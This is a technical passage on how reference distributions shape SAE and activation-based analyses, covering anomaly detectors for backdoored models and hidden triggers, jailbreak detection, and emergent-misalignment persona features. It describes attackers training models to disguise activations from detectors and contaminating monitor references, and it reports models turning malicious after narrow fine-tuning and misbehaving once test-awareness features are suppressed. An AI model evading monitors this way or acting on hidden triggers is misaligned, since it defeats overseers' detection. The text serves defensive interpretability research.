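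Johnston and colleagues tested this on models they had trained to behave in two ways. If a prompt mentioned a character like "Alice", the model gave its best answer. If it mentioned one like "Bob", the model followed a faulty rule that sometimes still gives the right answer. The detectors learned what is normal from easy questions with Alice-like names. They were then tested on picking out the Bob-like prompts among hard questions with new names.

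The first version of the test used only one name of each kind, so a detector could succeed by noticing that "Alice" was missing. With 16 names of each kind, detection became harder or stayed the same on every task but one.

The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. Counting SAE features that had never fired on the trusted questions also gave 0.74 on Llama, and the two detectors succeeded and failed on almost exactly the same tasks and layers (correlation 0.99). The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are averages over all the detectors:

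| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The Mahalanobis distance worked about as well on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer (0.83 on Mistral) as on those where their answers differ (0.79). Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to do this, since nobody could spot the faulty rule from a correct answer. But the detectors may be responding to how the model represents a Bob-like character rather than to the faulty rule. When a real model reasons badly, its prompt won't necessarily contain a name that signals this.

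Detectors based on activations have another weakness, which is that an attacker can design inputs or train a model so that harmful behavior produces normal-looking activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations for this reason. They make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and record each copy's error on a set of trusted inputs. They also record how far each copy departs from the original model's answer on the new input. The score is the average correlation between the two:

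score(x) = average over trusted inputs *t* of corr(error on *t*, error on *x*).

Suppose an image model labels a picture "airplane". If it relied on wings and engines, copies of the model that do worse on trusted pictures of airplanes should also do worse on this picture. If it instead relied on a checkerboard pattern that an attacker taught it to call an airplane, the copies' errors on the trusted pictures should be only weakly correlated with their errors on this one. A low correlation therefore suggests an unusual mechanism.

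Keenan and colleagues report AUROCs of at least 0.98 for detecting several kinds of hidden trigger in language models, including models trained to disguise their activations. They also improved on earlier methods for image models. These results are much better than those on the Alice and Bob models, but hidden triggers are a different and perhaps easier test, because the model is trained to respond to one specific cue. Johnston and colleagues used many names and tested the detectors on harder questions than those in the detectors' training data.

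Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must rely on weights that hardly affect normal behavior, because ordinary testing would otherwise expose it. But in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found a trigger that uses many of the same components as normal behavior. They studied three language models that switch from English to French or German after a particular three-word Latin phrase. In each model, they identified the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that matter most for the trigger and the ten that matter most for continuing ordinary French or German text. The Jaccard index for the two sets was between 0.18 and 0.43, meaning they shared three to six heads, whereas two sets chosen at random would usually share none.

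A detector whose reference data includes plenty of French may therefore give those heads low anomaly scores when the trigger activates them. It might still flag them for being active right after English text, as in the example of two units that rarely disagree. Lasnier and colleagues did not test detectors and leave open whether harmful triggers reuse existing components in the same way.

### Unusual is not the same as dangerous

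Most unusual inputs are harmless. In the small model trained on TinyStories, the average energy score was 528 for clean stories, 569 for stories with typos in half of their words, and 600 for Shakespeare. By this measure, Shakespeare is more anomalous than badly misspelled text. A detector with an English reference would presumably also give a high anomaly score to an ordinary question in Swahili.

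A change in the answers alone might have a similar effect. In one of the tasks from Johnston and colleagues, the answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy science questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. The average AUROC on Mistral was only 0.52, perhaps because ordinary Alice questions with the answer "false" already looked unusual.

Dangerous inputs can look normal. *TMT* (2026), a paper about robots with hidden triggers, points out that a robot under an attacker's control can make a series of reasonable movements toward the wrong object, while a harmless new task changes what the robot sees and does. A request for help with a scam email can also use everyday words and a familiar format.

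The best test with dangerous inputs to a language model is a jailbreak experiment by Suresh and colleagues. They gave 9,938 jailbreak prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, and 46% succeeded. Successful prompts activated an average of 10.2 of the 100 SAE features most correlated with success, while unsuccessful prompts activated 5.3. Some difference was inevitable because they chose the features for that correlation. A detector based on the number of additional active features classified prompts as successful or unsuccessful with 67.8% accuracy, compared with 54% for always guessing "unsuccessful".

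This experiment compares jailbreaks only with other jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how many harmless prompts the detector would flag, which an operator would need to know.

An alarm can be useful even if the input is harmless, because models often do worse on unusual text. Suresh and colleagues found that adding typos to 5% of the words in exam questions lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%. A high score could therefore be a reason to double-check the model's answer rather than to suspect the user. However, they compared averages over many questions, so it isn't clear how well the score predicts which individual answers are wrong.

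### When the reference contains the danger

A detector treats whatever is in its reference as normal, so the reference is contaminated if it contains the behavior the detector is supposed to catch. Attacks in the reference raise the thresholds of the units that respond to them, just as harmful conversations in recent traffic raise a monitor's threshold.

The Mahalanobis distance has a similar problem. Suppose harmless inputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, and attacks have a mean of *m* with the same spread. If a share ε of the reference consists of attacks, the overall mean is εm and the variance is 1 + ε(1 − ε)m². The distance of a typical attack along this direction is then

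(1 − ε)m / √(1 + ε(1 − ε)m²).

| Attacks in the reference | Distance if m = 10 | Largest possible distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | No limit |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 31.6 |
| 1% | 7.0 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 3.0 |

A few attacks in the reference have little effect here, but when they make up 10% of it, a typical attack is less than three standard deviations from the mean. More extreme attacks have hardly higher z-scores, because they also increase the variance. The limit in the last column is √((1 − ε)/ε), the same formula as for the z-score of a sparse feature.

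Contamination of an SAE-based detector can begin in the SAE's training text. If attacks are common there, the SAE may learn features for them, which lowers their reconstruction error. Those features also have a higher activation density, which lowers their weight in the energy score. The chat SAE that represented the refusal direction so well would probably give harmful requests lower anomaly scores than the Pile SAE would. An SAE that represents a danger better can therefore be worse for detecting it as an anomaly.

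*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses about 10,000 WildChat prompts as a benign reference and assumes that none of them contain the trigger for the hidden behavior. This is reasonable because an attacker would choose a secret trigger that almost never comes up by accident. The same assumption would be much less reasonable for ordinary misuse, because logs of real conversations contain it.

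### Narrow and broad references

A small, carefully checked reference is less likely to contain attacks, but many harmless inputs will look unusual compared with it. Adding more languages, formats and subjects reduces these false alarms but makes the reference more likely to contain attacks. It can also make strange inputs harder to detect, even if they resemble nothing in the reference.

Suppose English text has a mean of −5 along some direction, French text has a mean of +5, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The table shows distances for ordinary French text, at +5, and for a strange input at 0, where almost no English or French text falls.

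| Reference | French text | Strange input |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 10 | 5 |
| Half English, half French, with a single mean | 1 | 0 |
| English and French, with separate means | 0 | 5 |

With a single mean, the strange input looks more normal than any real French or English text, because it is exactly in the middle between the two. Separate means avoid this, and Müller and Hein use them for classes of images. Language models have no fixed classes, so a developer would have to group the reference text by language, topic or similarity.

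Another option is to compare each input only with its nearest neighbors in the reference. Johnston and colleagues tested one such method, the local outlier factor. Its average AUROC was 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama, slightly higher than the Mahalanobis distance's. But both approaches can miss a new attack if the reference contains a group of similar attacks, because the new one will be close to one of the means or to several neighbors.

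It may help to compare new inputs with a small trusted reference as a group, not just one at a time. Johnston and colleagues tried this with a method that looks for directions in which new inputs vary much more than trusted ones. It raised the average AUROC to 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. The trusted questions in that test contained no Bob-like prompts, so those prompts could not look normal merely because they were common among the new questions. In real traffic, a new group of harmless users would also create a direction with unusual variation, and someone would have to read the flagged conversations to tell these users from attackers.

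## Which reference distribution suits which purpose?

How broad the reference distribution should be depends on what you want to find out. Suppose a company runs a coding assistant, and a feature for error messages has an activation of 8 on a customer's request for malware. The results below, invented for this example, are all correct, but each answers a different question.

| Question | Reference | Result |
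|---|---|---|
| Is 8 unusual for this feature at all? | A broad corpus | Yes, the feature reaches 8 on only 1 token in 200,000 |
| Is 8 unusual for this service? | The service's recent traffic | No, the feature reaches 8 on 1 token in 300 |
| Does the feature respond to the request being for malware? | A control prompt that asks for a harmless program | No, the feature also reaches 8 on the control |
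| Did the latest training change the response? | The same prompt, given to the earlier model | Yes, the feature reached only 3 before |

A broad corpus suits tools such as Monitor, whose users may ask about anything. Recent traffic suits alarms, because the operator wants a known rate of false alarms on that traffic. The operator has to keep harmful conversations in it from raising the threshold, though. Both distributions usually require millions of tokens, since they are used to measure how rare an activation is. Comparing a prompt with a control, or a model with its earlier version, may take only a few dozen prompts, because the two texts are nearly or exactly the same. These comparisons measure the size of a difference, but not how rare the activation is.

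### Subtracting a control prompt

*Qwen-Scope* describes the usual method, which is to collect one group of texts with the property of interest and one without it, then pick the features whose average activations differ most. The two groups should otherwise be as similar as possible.

In this invented example, the target prompt is "Write a short email to a bank customer that tricks her into revealing her password." Two control prompts start with the same words, but one ends with "that thanks her for her loyalty" and the other with "that explains how to reset her password". The table shows each feature's highest activation in each prompt.

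| Feature | Tail quantile | Target | Thank-you control | Target minus thank-you | Reset control | Target minus reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat opening | 5 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Emails | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Banking | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Passwords | 4 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 6.8 | 0.2 |
| Deceiving people | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

If we divide the target's activations by the tail quantiles, the chat feature ranks first at 1.8 and the deception feature ranks last at 0.75. Subtracting the thank-you control removes the format and topic features, but the password feature still ranks above the deception feature. The deception feature ranks first only when we subtract the reset control, which also mentions a password.

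The chat, email and banking features peak in the opening that the prompts share. Each unit's activations there are the same in every prompt, so these features cancel exactly, as does the start marker.

Subtraction doesn't remove a unit's scale, however. If a unit's activations were ten times as large, the difference would be too. With many target and control prompts, researchers can use Cohen's *d*:

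d = (mean on targets − mean on controls) / s,

where *s* is a standard deviation that combines the spread within each group. A larger scale multiplies the top and bottom equally, so *d* doesn't change.

In the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic looked for directions in the model's activations that represent its recognition of being in a test. One direction is the activation vector at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the vector at the end of a control that differs by one word, "The following is a real scenario". Another pair, matched less closely, compares a message stating that the Assistant is undergoing testing with no statement at all, so the difference may also include features for any description of the Assistant.

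A single pair of prompts doesn't show how much the difference would vary with other wording. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) avoids this problem by using 1,520 pairs, meant to bring out more or less of traits such as autonomy and persistence. The comparison uses only the last token of each prompt so that differences in length don't distort it. But 800 of the pairs are variations on a small set of templates, so a feature that responds to a template's wording could still rank high.

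### Controls that differ in unintended ways

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared twenty introspective prompts, such as "what fascinates you?", with twenty about procedures such as cooking and repairing cars. They put all forty in the model's chat template, so both groups have the same format. The groups still differ in subject and in whether the user asks about the model itself. A feature that responds to being addressed as "you" could therefore be mistaken for an introspection feature.

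Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence of how much the choice of reference distribution matters, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They used a common method for finding "reasoning" features, comparing worked solutions to problems with ordinary text from the Pile. They cut all texts into 64-token pieces, took each feature's highest activation in each piece, and kept the 100 features with the largest Cohen's *d*. These features separated the two kinds of text well, with an average *d* between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main experiments.

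Worked solutions also contain typical words and phrases, such as "wait" and "let's break down". Ma and colleagues inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into the ordinary text. This raised the activations of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. These percentages include features with small effects and features that responded to only one of several ways of inserting the tokens. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% of features showed a large effect.

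For the features that passed this test, a language model wrote counterexamples. Some contained no reasoning but activated the feature strongly, and others paraphrased reasoning but hardly activated it. Ma and colleagues tested 248 features in this way, and none met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The criteria are strict, and reasoning could be spread over many features. But the result shows that a large difference in activation between two groups of text is weak evidence for what a feature represents. A better control would contain the same stock phrases without the reasoning.

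### What did training change?

Comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts avoids having to match texts. The best-known example is *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, in which Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the SAE features responsible for emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

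They used 44 prompts that can bring out malicious answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They ran the prompts through the original model and a fine-tuned version, ignored the system message, and averaged each feature's activation over the remaining tokens. The ranking rule was

change = average in the fine-tuned model − average in the original model.

They averaged this change over nine fine-tuned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. Of the SAE's 2.1 million features, they kept the 1,000 with the largest increases.

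Next, they steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to every token's vector. They adjusted the strength for the 40 most effective features so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and ended up with the ten that most strongly control misalignment.

The most effective feature, called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them rarer. In the main comparison, the increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the model's misalignment score was still 0%.

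The ranking alone would not have identified this feature. It ranked tenth by change in activation, and none of the nine features above it made the final list. One feature on the list ranked 573rd. The ranking also uses raw activations, so features with a large scale tend to rank higher.

The order also depends on the prompts. Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking with 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the 44 prompts. These are six of the ten features:

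| Feature | Rank on the 44 prompts | Rank on fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | Below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | Below 1,000 |

The toxic persona and sarcasm features stayed in the top 100, so someone could have found them without knowing which questions bring out the bad behavior. Two of the ten features would have missed the cutoff, so they would not have been tested with steering.

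### A control for the fine-tuning itself

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice teaches a model about medicine as well as bad advice. Suppose a feature for medical terms averages 1 in the original model and 4 after training on either good or bad medical advice. A sarcasm feature averages 0.1 in the original model, stays there after training on good advice, and rises to 0.9 after training on bad advice. The model trained on bad advice then differs from the original by 3 on the medical feature and 0.8 on the sarcasm feature, but it differs from the model trained on good advice by 0 on the medical feature and 0.8 on the sarcasm feature.

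Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues used this control on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They fine-tuned each model separately on good and bad advice about medicine, law and security, then compared the two versions on the same 44 prompts.

Even with the better control, most of the 200 features with the largest increases had no obvious connection to misalignment. Many responded to particular tokens or to the structure of a prompt or conversation. Vetter and colleagues therefore hand-picked about 30 candidates per model from the features' descriptions, and 20% of these caused misalignment when added to a well-behaved model. The strongest, a Gemma 3 feature for jailbreak personas, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

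A feature's rank did not predict how well steering with it worked, but its description helped predict this. In three of the models, steering with features chosen by their descriptions produced misaligned answers 2.2% to 4.6% of the time on average, at the best strength for each. For 50 features drawn at random from the same top 200, the average was 0.2% or less. The result therefore depends on the broad corpus the descriptions are based on, even though the ranking doesn't.

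The findings don't depend entirely on one ranking rule. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* ranks features differently, by taking the average difference between the two models' activation vectors and projecting it onto the SAE's features. Three of the four Llama features that Vetter and colleagues found to cause misalignment had already appeared in that paper.

### Good and bad answers to the same prompt

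A change in activation may not cause a change in behavior. To look for causes more directly, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, compared a good and a bad answer that a single misaligned model gave to each of 35 prompts.

Each feature's score was its attribution for the bad answer minus its attribution for the good one, so features that favor the bad answer score high. Subtracting activations on the prompt would have given zero for every feature, because the prompt is the same for both answers.

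The top 100 features by this measure included more that could increase or reduce misalignment through steering than the top 100 by change in activation did. The method also doesn't need an earlier model, but it does need a baseline. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used the average activation over a large set of prompts, so their version still relies on a broad reference distribution.

### Averages and chosen prompts

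An average over prompts can hide how unevenly a feature changes. A feature that rises by 11 on four of 44 prompts and stays the same on the rest has an average increase of 1, so it ranks above a feature that rises by 0.9 on every prompt. The first may respond to a subject that happens to come up in four prompts, while the second reflects a general change. Reporting the share of prompts on which each feature increased would distinguish them.

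Effects on behavior can also be limited to the chosen prompts. Anthropic compared versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from different points in training and found four features that had become more active on tests of misalignment, including one for fake or suspicious content. The researchers then suppressed these features and other directions related to testing, including those from the pairs of prompts described above.

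The model normally never misbehaved in 100 invented scenarios that gave it the chance. Suppressing some of the directions raised the rate to as much as 8% or 9%, while suppressing ten random features left it at zero. The rate rose to only a few percent on a set of 50 research-sabotage scenarios and stayed at zero on a test about financial crimes. Anthropic calls the effect "highly dataset-dependent". A study that used only the first set of scenarios would have made the effect seem more general than it is.

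### A procedure for selecting units

These steps apply to any of the four references:

1. Write down the question before looking at any units, and choose the reference that answers it. Trying several references first makes it easy to keep whichever one gives the most interesting list.

2. Match format and length. Put the reference text in the same chat template as the new prompts. If each text's score is its highest activation, use texts of equal length, because longer ones have more chances to reach a high value.

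3. Exclude special tokens from both the reference and the new prompts. Identical openings cancel when the model is the same, but two versions of a model can have different activations on the same start marker. Where excluding the first token isn't enough, as in Qwen-2.5-7B, another option is to train the SAE differently. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the vectors before training and added it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, this raised the share of the 50 most important features that recur in another training run from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%.

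4. Count exceedances on ordinary prompts of the kind under study. At 4.6 positive exceedances per token, the average for Llama's neurons with 1-in-100,000 thresholds, 10,000 tokens should produce about 46,000. If there are 400,000, the reference doesn't fit the prompts. A total close to 46,000 is reassuring but not conclusive, since some neurons may exceed their thresholds too often and others too rarely.

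5. Rank the units again with a second corpus or, for a comparison of models, a second set of prompts. Units near the top of both lists are safer choices. A unit that appears on only one list may still matter, but any claim about it should name the text that put it there.

6. Test the top units causally. Suppress or amplify each one, measure the behavior, and do the same with random units at the same strength. Drawing the random units from the same list, as Vetter and colleagues did, shows whether the final choice adds anything to the ranking.

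Editing the prompt is another causal test, and it doesn't require access to the model's activations. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* describes an automated system that changes one part of a prompt, collects 30 new responses, and measures how often a behavior occurs. Thirty responses are enough to detect only large effects. If the true rate is 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so an apparent rise from 50% to 60% could easily be chance.

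In the same work, a language model that could look up SAE features predicted the results of such edits no better than one that only read the transcript. The features usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but not whether one caused the other. Most of the behaviors were simple, so features might help more with behavior that is hard to test by editing prompts.

### The stability check

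Reranking shows whether the same units come out on top, but their explanations may be unstable too. After finding that explanation scores changed with the corpus and the choice of examples, van der Ben and colleagues proposed a check to run before relying on such scores. Researchers repeat the evaluation several times while changing one factor, by default the random draw of examples. They then apply two thresholds:

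| Measure | Passes if | Meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average ICC | At least 0.5 | A feature's score changes too much between runs |
| Top-*k* Jaccard lift | At least 2 | The highest-scoring features are close to a random selection |

With random draws, none of the four scores in their own experiments would pass the ICC threshold, since the highest value was 0.35. Passing wouldn't prove that the explanations are right either, because a method can give the same wrong answer every time.

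The lift threshold is easy to pass. With 250 features and top-ten lists, a single shared feature gives a lift of about 2.6, which is enough. With all of Llama's neurons and top-50 lists, one shared neuron gives a lift of about 185, even though the other 49 neurons in each list differ. For lists drawn from many units, the number of shared units is more informative than the lift.

Van der Ben and colleagues also propose a checklist of what every study should report:

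| Field | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and kind of text |
| Sampling | Number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation |
| Explainer | Name and version of the model that writes the explanations |
| Stability | ICC, top-*k* Jaccard lift or both |

The checklist is for comparing explanation scores, so it leaves out much of what determines whether a unit counts as highly active. It doesn't cover the scaling rule, the tail quantile, the cutoff for counting a feature as active, excluded tokens, the chat template, or whether positive and negative activations have separate thresholds. It also omits the scoring model, which van der Ben and colleagues kept the same throughout and list as another possible source of instability.

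Most of these details fit in a sentence or two. For example, a project could report that it divided each neuron's positive activations by that neuron's 1-in-100,000 quantile. It could add that the reference was 3 billion tokens, half chat and half web text, in the model's chat template and without special tokens, and that 38 of the top 50 neurons stayed there when it used only the chat half.
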